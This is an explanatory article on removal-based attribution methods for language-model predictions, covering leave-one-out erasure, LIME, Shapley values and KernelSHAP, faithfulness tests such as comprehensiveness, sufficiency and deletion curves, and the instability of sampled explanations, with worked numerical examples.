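# Explaining a language model's predictions by removing words: erasure, marginalisation and where they fail

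## What does it mean to explain a prediction by removing words?

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Some language models continue a passage or answer questions, and others sort texts into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. A model computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can work out the reasons for an output by reading the weights. Removal methods look for those reasons by deleting or replacing words in the input, running the model again and comparing the new output with the old one. A word gets a large score if removing it changes the output a great deal, and a score of zero if removing it changes nothing.

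A sentiment classifier is a model that estimates how positive or negative a sentence is. To find which words drive the estimate, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words one at a time and recorded how well the classifier then predicted the correct label. Their sentences came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of review sentences with sentiment labels from human readers. One of them, "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", was rated strongly positive. In their most accurate classifier, "bonehead" scored −0.82, where a negative score means that erasing the word improved the prediction. The word counted as evidence against the correct label, although a human reader takes it as part of the compliment.

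Such a number is called an attribution score, and it measures how much one piece of the input contributed to one output. It describes how the model handles the sentence, and only indirectly the sentence itself.

### From text to a number

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Harbecke (2021) explains in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that splitting words into parts lets words with a similar spelling or the same root share what the model learns about them. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called the token vector or embedding. Li and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers in some experiments, while large models use thousands. Further layers of the network then mix the vectors, so "flies" has different representations in "time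 flies" and "fruit flies".

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. To turn logits into class probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 0.5 and grows without limit as *p* approaches one. With two classes, the log-odds of "positive" is its logit minus the logit of "negative".

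A removal method can measure the change in any of these quantities, and the size of the score depends on which one it uses. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.99 probability of being positive, and removing one word lowers this to 0.90. The logits below are one pair of values that would produce those probabilities.

| Output watched | Whole review | One word removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
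| Probability of "positive" | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Log-odds of "positive" | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Logit of "positive" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The word looks minor in probability but substantial in log-odds, because the odds have fallen from 99 to 1 down to 9 to 1. In a review on which the classifier is undecided, removing a word might lower the probability from 0.55 to 0.46. The probability score is again 0.09, but the log-odds score is only 0.36, less than a sixth of the first word's. The log-odds score also depends on the base of the logarithm. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) uses base 2, which would turn the 2.4 in the table into 3.5.

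When a method removes one word at a time, probability and log-odds rank the words of a review in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. The rankings can differ when a method averages over many altered inputs. A single logit can also give a different ranking, because it can fall by the same amount as the competing logit, leaving the probability unchanged.

### Four choices

Four choices define any removal method: what to remove, what the input becomes after the removal, which output to watch, and how to combine the observed changes into scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, use nearly the same scheme to describe 26 published methods in a common way. They count three choices because they take the division of the input into features as given. For text, this division should be a separate choice because it is seldom obvious.

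The unit removed may be a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. If the tokenizer splits "bonehead" into "bone" and "head", removing one half leaves a different word, so the score reflects both the loss of the old word and the addition of the new one. Li and colleagues also erased single numbers inside token vectors, and searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision.

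The removal operator is the rule that determines what the input becomes when a word is removed. Deletion closes the gap and gives "the smartest comedy of the summer". A placeholder keeps the position and fills it with a token that stands for an unknown or hidden word. A zero vector also keeps the position but replaces the token's numbers with zeros. In models where each token gathers information from the others through attention, one can block attention to that position. Substituting another word gives something like "the smartest romantic comedy of the summer".

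Covert and colleagues count a feature as removed when any two inputs that agree on all the remaining features give the same model output after the removal. Some well-known methods fail this condition. Blurring part of a photograph, for instance, leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. In text, a substitute chosen based on the original word would also fail, because it would carry information about that word. A method that meets the condition can still cause problems, because the altered text may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

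**Which output to measure.** Besides choosing between probability, log-odds and logit, one must choose a class. Li and colleagues measured the output for the correct label, which is why "bonehead" came out negative. Had they used the label the classifier preferred, a word that pushed it into a mistake would have scored positive. Both scores are valid, but the first shows which words helped the model to be correct, while the second shows which words led it to its answer. One can also measure the average error over a whole dataset, but this describes the model's general behaviour and doesn't explain any one prediction.

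**How to combine the changes.** Write *u*(*S*) for the watched output when only the tokens in the set *S* remain, and *D* for the full set. The simplest rule scores token *i* by removing it alone from the full input:

score of *i* = *u*(*D*) − *u*(*D* without *i*)

This is leave-one-out, also called erasure or occlusion. The reverse rule starts from an empty input and adds the token alone, which gives *u*({*i*}) − *u*(∅). The two rules can disagree. Suppose the other five words of the review stay fixed, and the probability of "positive" is 0.80 with both "smartest" and "bonehead" in place, 0.30 without "smartest", 0.95 without "bonehead" and 0.55 without either. Removing one word from the full review gives "smartest" a score of 0.50 and "bonehead" −0.15. Adding one word to the review that lacks both gives 0.40 and −0.25. The classifier is the same in both calculations, but each word's score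 depends on whether the other word is present.

Other rules look at many combinations of words. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs from many copies of the input with random words removed, and the Shapley value is a token's average contribution over all orders in which the tokens could be added. Both need more computation than leave-one-out, which takes one run per token and one for the full input. Seven words have 128 subsets, and twenty have more than a million, so in practice LIME and Shapley methods work from samples.

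The choices are independent of each other, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Some methods with different names differ in only one choice. Occlusion, as they use the term, sets a feature to zero, while Prediction Difference Analysis averages over the values the feature might plausibly have had. Both remove features individually and measure the effect on the prediction, so any difference between their scores for an input comes from the removal operator.

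### What the methods need from the model

Removal methods can work without access to the model's internals. Harbecke writes that occlusion "only uses the predictions of a model". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the same point in *RISE* about their method, which scores the pixels of an image by hiding random parts of it and recording the classifier's confidence. A user can therefore apply such methods to a model that a company offers only through an online interface. The interface must return something more detailed than a label, or most removals will appear to change nothing. The removal must also be an edit to the text, because using zero vectors or blocking attention requires access to the network itself.

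Gradient methods, the main alternative, always require access to the model's internals. The gradient of an output *f* with respect to a token vector *x*ᵢ, written ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, measures how fast the output changes as each number in the vector changes slightly. For a vector of 50 numbers, the gradient also has 50 numbers, which a gradient method must combine into one score for the token, for example by adding them up. The word stays in the sentence throughout, so the gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in the word's vector rather than the effect of a complete change, which a removal method measures.

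Several removal methods use a second model, a masked language model, to supply substitute words. During training, some of the tokens in a text are hidden (15 percent for BERT, the best-known example), and the model learns to predict each one from the text on both sides. For any gap, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When Pham and colleagues hid the word "stepping" in a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979, "rolling" 0.005 and "casting" 0.002. BERT can also be the model whose predictions are explained. With an added classification layer and further training, it becomes a sentiment classifier, and many experiments on removal methods explain classifiers of this kind.

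### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two qualities of an explanation that earlier work often failed to distinguish. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

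Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot settle whether they are faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions does not settle it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

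A faithful explanation can also differ from the one a person would give. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that marks the road is faithful to that classifier, but it loses points when compared with the outline a person would draw around the car. Jacovi and Goldberg add that explanations simplify the model, so none short of the full model can be perfectly faithful. They ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

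### The tests

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a prediction, so researchers can only test explanations indirectly. Most of these tests also remove words, but to check scores that a method has already produced.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets with evidence marked by people, set out two of the most common tests. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the class that the model predicted, and *r* the tokens with the highest scores. Then:

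comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

If the probability for the film review is 0.80, falls to 0.30 without "smartest" and is 0.75 for "smartest" alone, that one-word explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, and these names confuse many readers. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. With this averaging, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093 on longer film reviews, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores. Both tests are still used for today's models, and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) list them among the measures of faithfulness in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*.

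The deletion curve applies the same idea in steps. We remove tokens in order of their scores, highest first, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. For images, Petsiuk and colleagues summarise the plot by the area under it, which is small if the probability falls early. If three equal steps take the probability from 0.95 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the area is 0.54 (counting the full width of the plot as one). If another ranking takes it from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, the area is 0.74, which is worse. Their insertion test adds the highest-scored parts first, so a large area is better. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) used an early version of the deletion test for text, setting word vectors to zero in order of score and tracking the classifier's accuracy. Some authors instead report the area *over* the deletion curve, where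 larger is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses both conventions.

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, retrains the model after the removal, which takes a lot of computation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, so that the model would be trained as well as tested on altered inputs. They score the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring fraction in each with an uninformative value, train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data. They repeat the training five times to reduce the effect of chance. The further accuracy falls, the better the scores picked out useful information. When Pham and colleagues ran the test on a sentiment classifier, removing 10, 20 and then 30 percent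 of the tokens, accuracy fell from about 93 percent to about 67 percent.

Overlap with the words people marked is a test of plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of tokens marked by both the person and the method by the number marked by either, and count a match above 0.5. If a person marks only "smartest" and a method marks "smartest bonehead comedy", the overlap is one token out of three, which is not a match. Token F1 is more lenient. It combines the share of the method's tokens that the person also marked (one third) with the share of the person's tokens that the method found (all of them), and gives 0.5 here.

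The last test checks whether the scores depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, recompute the scores and see whether they change. Pham and colleagues randomise only the classification layer, then record how much the scores of individual words change in sign and size. If "smartest" scores 0.50 both before and after randomisation, the score cannot have come from anything the layer had learned.

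## How does removing one word at a time work?

The simplest removal method, leave-one-out, began outside language processing. Harbecke credits it to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who proposed it in 2008 to explain any classifier's prediction for one row of a table, such as the age, sex and ticket class of a ship's passenger. They varied one value with the others fixed, averaged the resulting predictions and subtracted that average from the original prediction.

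Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a similar test to find out whether an image classifier recognises an object or only its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the classifier's top prediction became "tennis ball".

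The natural counterpart in text is to delete a word. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with image captions, using a network that predicts what the picture shows. They scored each word by how much deleting it changed the network's internal representation of the caption. Deleting "pizza" from one caption changed the best-matching photograph from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like dishes. The scores also depended on grammar. Several nouns scored high as the subject of a sentence but low as the second item in a pair, the position of "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". Later that year, Li and colleagues applied erasure to sentiment classifiers and also erased single numbers inside word vectors. They used the results to look for the classifiers' mistakes.

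### From one deletion to a score

To compute leave-one-out scores, we delete one token, record how much the model's output falls, and put the token back before deleting the next. The same procedure works for models that write text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a version that removes one piece of the material in the prompt at a time and measures how much the log-probability of the whole response falls.

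If the output is a class probability, a word's scores for all the classes add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one both before and after the deletion. A word that adds 0.09 to the probability of "positive" must lower the other classes' probabilities by 0.09 in total. Harbecke considers this desirable because a word then can't count as evidence for every class at once.

Li and colleagues measured a relative change instead. Let *L* be the classifier's loss on a text, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when that probability is one, and it grows as the probability falls. The score of a word in one text is then:

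(*L* without the word − *L*) / *L*

A word's overall score is the average of this over all the test examples containing the word. (The paper's printed equation reverses the subtraction, but the scores in its tables fit the order given here.) The score has no upper limit, but it cannot go below −1, which would mean the deletion removed the entire loss. The −0.82 for "bonehead" means erasing the word removed 82 percent of the loss. If the classifier had given the correct label a probability of 0.20, for example, the deletion would have raised it to 0.75.

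Dividing by *L* makes the score very sensitive to the classifier's initial confidence. If a deletion lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.35, the score is about 103 when the probability started at 0.99, but about 1.1 when it started at 0.60. A few near-certain predictions can therefore dominate a word's average score.

The amount of computation grows with the length of the text. A hotel review of 120 tokens takes 121 runs of the model, which a small classifier can do quickly. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would take 100,001 runs, so for long inputs people usually remove whole sentences or passages. Gradients can approximate the results with less computation, because one backward pass through the network covers all the tokens.

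### What Li and colleagues found

In their first experiments, they erased parts of word vectors. They trained small networks to predict properties of words, such as part of speech, prefix and frequency, from vectors of 50 numbers. They then set one position in the vectors to zero throughout the data and measured the relative change in loss. With GloVe vectors, a widely used ready-made set, position 31 dominated almost every task. When they retrained the networks without it, position 26 became dominant. The networks spread their reliance over most of the other positions only when retrained without both.

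The values in both positions correlated with how common a word is. Retraining without these two positions barely changed accuracy at tagging parts of speech, which was 0.912 with all 50 positions and 0.914 without the two. The error in predicting word frequency rose more, from 0.349 to 0.413. A high erasure score thus shows that a trained network relies on an input, but another network might do equally well without it.

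For sentiment, Li and colleagues compared three classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A plain recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary. An LSTM adds gates that control what enters and leaves the summary, and a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions. With five classes, from very negative to very positive, their accuracies were 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 percent. These are the average scores of four words:

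| Word erased | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.70 | 3.29 | 9.52 |
| worst | 0.97 | 4.70 | 7.74 |
| hated | 4.34 | 3.51 | 6.56 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.36 | 3.73 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help LSTMs focus on words that carry sentiment. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it because greater confidence could also raise them. A classifier that is more confident in its correct answers has a smaller loss to divide by, so it gets higher scores than a less confident one even if deleting a word lowers both classifiers' probabilities by the same amount.

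Li and colleagues listed the words with the most negative scores, such as "bonehead", to see where the classifiers go wrong. For the bidirectional LSTM, the lowest score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The classifier gave too much weight to praise that the reviewer had limited to one actress. In "i kept thinking over and over again, 'i should be enjoying this'", the word "enjoying" scored −0.81 because the reviewer was not enjoying the film. Other words on the list described the plot or the audience, such as "misses", which scored −0.82 in a sentence about "an audience that misses the summer blockbusters".

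These patterns suggest what to test next, such as more sentences with "but" or "should". But finding them requires the correct labels, and some of the scores are poor evidence about the word. One review in the dataset consists of the word "brimful" and a full stop. Erasing "brimful" improved the plain recurrent network's prediction, with a score of −0.86, but the network was then classifying only a full stop. Replacing the word with a placeholder would have kept its position, although placeholders cause other problems.

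### Words that back each other up, and words that need each other

A more basic weakness of leave-one-out is that it can give a word a score of 0 because another word in the text has the same effect, even if the model handles every shortened text sensibly. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains "great", "wonderful" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. When a review contains both, deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.95, so each word scores 0, even though deleting both would lower the probability by 0.45.

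Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.90 if "not" and "bad" are both present, and 0.50 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the probability by 0.40, so each word scores 0.40. The scores add up to 0.80, but deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.40.

| Words in the review | Score of each | Sum of scores | Effect of deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "wonderful" | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
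| "not", "bad" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Adding each word alone to a review that lacks both reverses the errors. "Great" and "wonderful" score 0.45 each, which adds up to twice what it should, while "not" and "bad" score 0. As Covert and colleagues explain, each of these rules relies on a single comparison and so neglects interactions between words. Shapley values average over many comparisons but require much more computation.

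Words sometimes look redundant only because their effect is measured in probability. Suppose "great" and "wonderful" each add 3 to the log-odds of a review that starts at 0. The probability is 0.998 with both words and 0.953 with one, so removing either word lowers it by only about 0.045. In log-odds, each word scores 3, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 6. Switching to log-odds does not help in the earlier example, because the output there is the same with one word as with two.

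Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this weakness by asking someone for the value of "1 OR 1", which is 1 if at least one side is 1. If we hide either side, the person can still answer correctly, so a method that hides one side at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this an incorrect explanation.

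In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in current models. Long documents often repeat a fact, for example in a chart and in the sentence that describes it. The researchers asked four models questions about such facts, each with six pages that stated the answer at least twice. When they hid only the statement that the benchmark lists as the evidence, 76 to 94 percent of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they hid every statement they had found, 20 to 53 percent did. Between 41 percent (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 56 percent (a small text-only model) of the correct answers stayed correct when they hid one statement but became wrong when they hid them all. Each model's result rests on only 25 to 32 questions, selected because the facts had copies.

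Yuan and colleagues defend the zero score in a limited sense, because the model does not need that one statement. But the score does not mean that the answer is independent of the fact. Hiding every copy of the statement reveals the dependence, though it cannot show which copy the model used.

A model's memory can also hold a copy of information in the input, and no edit to the input can remove that copy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out can distinguish between claims that a model drew from supplied documents and claims already in its memory. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Removing all the documents at once scored 0.619 to 0.751.

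Removing one word at a time can also make the opposite error and give too much credit to words that depend on each other. This happens in current models. A model that answers from documents needs both the question and the evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence, so the question can receive overwhelming credit.

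### Searching for the smallest set of words

One way to handle redundancy is to look for a group of words instead of scoring each word separately. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classifier's decision. If a probability of 0.50 does not count as positive, that set is "great" and "wonderful" together in the first review above, and either "not" or "bad" alone in the second.

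Checking every set of words is impossible for long texts, since a 120-word review has more than 10³⁶ subsets. Instead, a second model goes through the text and decides whether to keep or delete each word. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and learns from rewards, while the classifier stays fixed. The reward is 0 if the classifier's decision stays the same and 1 divided by the number of deleted words if it changes, so changing the decision by deleting two words earns 0.50 and by deleting ten earns 0.10. A penalty for switching often between keeping and deleting encourages the model to remove whole phrases.

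Li and colleagues searched for the smallest set of words whose deletion would change a model's decision, using TripAdvisor hotel reviews in which guests had rated service, location, rooms and value from 1 to 5. In the examples they print, the deleted phrases mostly concern the aspect being rated. The search had to delete more words to change the decision of a bidirectional LSTM than that of a memory network, a model that uses attention to select relevant words and sentences. With the LSTM, it also sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. They took this as a sign that the memory network is the better classifier, and its accuracy was higher. But they give only four reviews as evidence, and the LSTM predicted the rating for rooms correctly only 29.8 percent of the time. The search also doesn't guarantee the smallest set, and it doesn't measure how much each word in the set contributed.

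### When one word is several tokens

Splitting words into tokens creates more inputs whose effects depend on each other. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", and a classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.20 when "un" is deleted, because "watchable" is praise, but only to 0.85 when "watchable" is deleted and the fragment "un" remains. Deleting the whole word lowers it to 0.60. Scored by the drop in probability, the two tokens get 0.70 and 0.05, which add up to 0.75, but the whole word gets only 0.30. Harbecke notes that explanation methods often add up the scores of a word's tokens. For leave-one-out, deleting all of a word's tokens together is safer and takes fewer runs.

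Erasing a word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as happens in one of Li and colleagues' examples. Their dataset splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't", and a very positive review praises a well-acted film that "is n't above a little broad comedy". Erasing "n't" improved the bidirectional LSTM's prediction, giving the token a score of −0.75. But the shortened sentence means that the film *is* above a little broad comedy, so the score compares predictions for two opposite statements.

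## How is credit divided when many words are removed at once?

Leave-one-out gives redundant words no credit and counts the joint effect of "not" and "bad" twice, because it removes words only one at a time. Other methods remove many different combinations of words and divide the resulting changes in output among the words. The two best known are LIME and the Shapley value.

### LIME: a simple model fitted to thinned copies

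*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining any classifier from its outputs alone. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the released software handles text. For a review with 40 different words, LIME draws a random number between 1 and 40, say 12, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It then runs the model on the shortened copy and records the output. By default, it makes 5,000 copies.

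Each copy then gets a weight for its closeness to the original. If *t* is the fraction of words removed, the weight is:

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls as more words are removed, and its default is 0.25. At that default, a copy missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, a copy missing half has 0.50, and a copy missing nine tenths has 0.02.

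Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the copies. The linear model predicts the output as a constant plus one coefficient for every word still present, and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. It also adds a small penalty for large coefficients, which has little effect with 5,000 copies. A word's coefficient is its attribution score. Ribeiro and colleagues show the user only a few words, which they select before the final fit.

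In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The reason was in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. This word count supports LIME's explanation, but most LIME scores don't have that much support.

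Because LIME deletes every copy of a word together, it can't score each occurrence separately. If a review contains "not" once before "bad" and once before "good", LIME gives the word a single score for both places.

### What the coefficients measure

Mardaoui and Garreau derived LIME's coefficients mathematically for models simple enough to understand without LIME. Their proofs cover models whose input is a list of word counts, with more weight given to words that are rare in other documents (TF-IDF). These models ignore word order, so the proofs do not apply directly to BERT or its successors.

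Within those limits, LIME does well. As the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values. If the model only checks whether one particular word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If it checks that several words are all present, those words get large coefficients and the rest get coefficients close to zero. If the model is linear, a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient in the model and its TF-IDF value. The coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of the coefficients for each.

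In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, 5,000 copies were enough for LIME to match these predictions closely. Their proof guarantees a close match only with far more copies. The required number grows with the ninth power of the number of different words and includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth.

Their formulas also give LIME's scores for the two pairs of words from the previous section. Suppose the review is long and only the two words affect the output. With the default weights, "great" and "wonderful" get about 0.16 each, and "not" and "bad" about 0.25 each. Both results are more sensible than those of leave-one-out, but neither pair's scores add up to the effect of deleting both words. The first pair totals 0.33 instead of 0.45, and the second 0.51 instead of 0.40. This error arises because the closeness weights give more weight to copies that keep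 most of the words, which pulls the scores towards those of leave-one-out.

Changing the bandwidth can reverse the sign of a word's score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

### The Shapley value: averaging over every order

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For text, the tokens are the members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output for an empty one. When the tokens are added to the empty input one at a time, each gets credit for the change it causes. A token's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the tokens.

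For the two pairs of words, there are only two orders to consider, because the other words have no effect:

| Word added first | Credit for the first | Credit for the second |
|---|---|---|
| "great" or "wonderful" | 0.45 | 0 |
| "not" or "bad" | 0 | 0.40 |

Each word comes first in half of the orders, so "great" and "wonderful" get (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225 each, and "not" and "bad" get (0 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.20 each. The scores in each pair now add up to the pair's joint effect.

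With *n* tokens, and *u*(*S*) again for the output when only the tokens in the set *S* remain, the general formula is:

value of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *u*(*S* with *i*) − *u*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in *S* come before *i*.

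The main argument for the Shapley formula is that no other formula satisfies all four conditions listed in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024). *Efficiency* means that the scores add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one. *Symmetry* means that two tokens with the same effect on every set get the same score. The *null player* condition means that a token that never changes the output gets zero. *Additivity* means that the scores for the sum of two outputs are the sums of the scores for each. Leave-one-out satisfies every condition except efficiency, so the case for preferring Shapley values depends on whether the scores should add up to that difference in output.

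Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for support for Shapley values in human judgement. They asked people to divide credit for a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 for a patient with either symptom alone, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. When a patient has both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, because the symptom added first raises the score by 5, the second lowers it by 3, and the Shapley value averages over the two orders. Leave-one-out would give each symptom −3. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME. But people were told to share out a total, so the experiment assumed efficiency, the requirement that the credits add up to that total.

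Leave-one-out is still the better choice for a user who wants to know what would happen if a word were missing. Deleting either "great" or "wonderful" alone leaves the probability unchanged, and deleting both lowers it by 0.45. None of these deletions lowers it by 0.225, the credit each word receives. The conditions also take *u*(*S*) as given, so they don't specify what the model should receive in place of the missing words.

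### Estimating the values from samples

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the tokens, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n tokens, so each additional token doubles the time. For 30 tokens, that is more than a billion runs, or about 12 days at a thousand runs per second.

Permutation sampling follows the definition but uses only a few random orders. It adds the tokens one by one in each order, records how much each token changes the output, and averages each token's changes over the orders. One order of a 120-token review takes 121 runs, as many as leave-one-out, and later orders can reuse the outputs for the empty and the full review. The changes in any order sum to the difference between those two outputs, so the scores have the correct total even after one order. But the scores for individual words may still be far off, since one order gives all of the credit to either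 "great" or "wonderful".

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a linear fit like LIME's. They proved that the fit gives exact Shapley values if it includes every subset, if the coefficients must add up to the total effect, and if a subset that keeps *k* of the *n* tokens has this weight:

weight = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of subsets of size *k*. In a ten-token text, a subset with one token kept or one token missing has a weight of 0.1, 70 times the weight of a subset with five tokens kept. LIME gives nearly empty copies of the text almost no weight, while KernelSHAP gives them as much as nearly complete ones. In practice, KernelSHAP samples subsets, drawing those with higher weights more often, and fits the linear model to the sample.

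Later work has improved the sampling. One method pairs every subset with its complement, so a copy reading "smartest bonehead comedy" comes with another reading "the of the summer". Every token then appears in exactly half of the copies. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing makes KernelSHAP's estimates more precise. Musco and Witter changed the odds of drawing each subset. Their version, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size, which is nearly how LIME draws its copies. They proved that a number of runs roughly proportional to *n* log *n* is enough for a fit close to the best possible. In their experiments, its error was about half that of the standard KernelSHAP software, which already used pairing.

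### How much the scores change between runs

LIME, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP all rely on random draws, so a second run on the same model and text gives different scores. Later measurements on text do not support Ribeiro and colleagues' description of LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", at least for the sample sizes people often use.

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, used a version of BERT to classify 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and explained each prediction five times, changing only the random draws. They compared the runs by rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs rank the tokens in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also counted how many of the top five tokens two runs shared.

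| Method | Rank correlation | Shared tokens in top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

The first three sample sizes were typical of published work at the time. With 200 samples, two explanations of the same prediction shared only about one of their five most important tokens. Results were somewhat better on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where the correlation was 0.24 with 200 samples and 0.76 with 8,000. Explanations became less stable as texts grew longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases often decide the label, and that a small sample may contain too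 few copies of the text with those phrases intact.

Lundberg and Lee found KernelSHAP more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of runs, but they tested it on decision trees with 10 and 100 inputs. The choice is less clear for text. Permutation sampling ranked all the tokens of the Yelp reviews more consistently, while KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples agreed slightly better on the top five and took less time. On MNLI the two had nearly the same rank correlation.

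LIME's explanations also vary. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82 and 84 percent on two collections of shorter texts and 71.5 percent on long film reviews, where small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below about 4,000. The problem also occurs with data other than text. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one prediction by a random forest, a model built from many decision trees. Only three inputs were selected every time.

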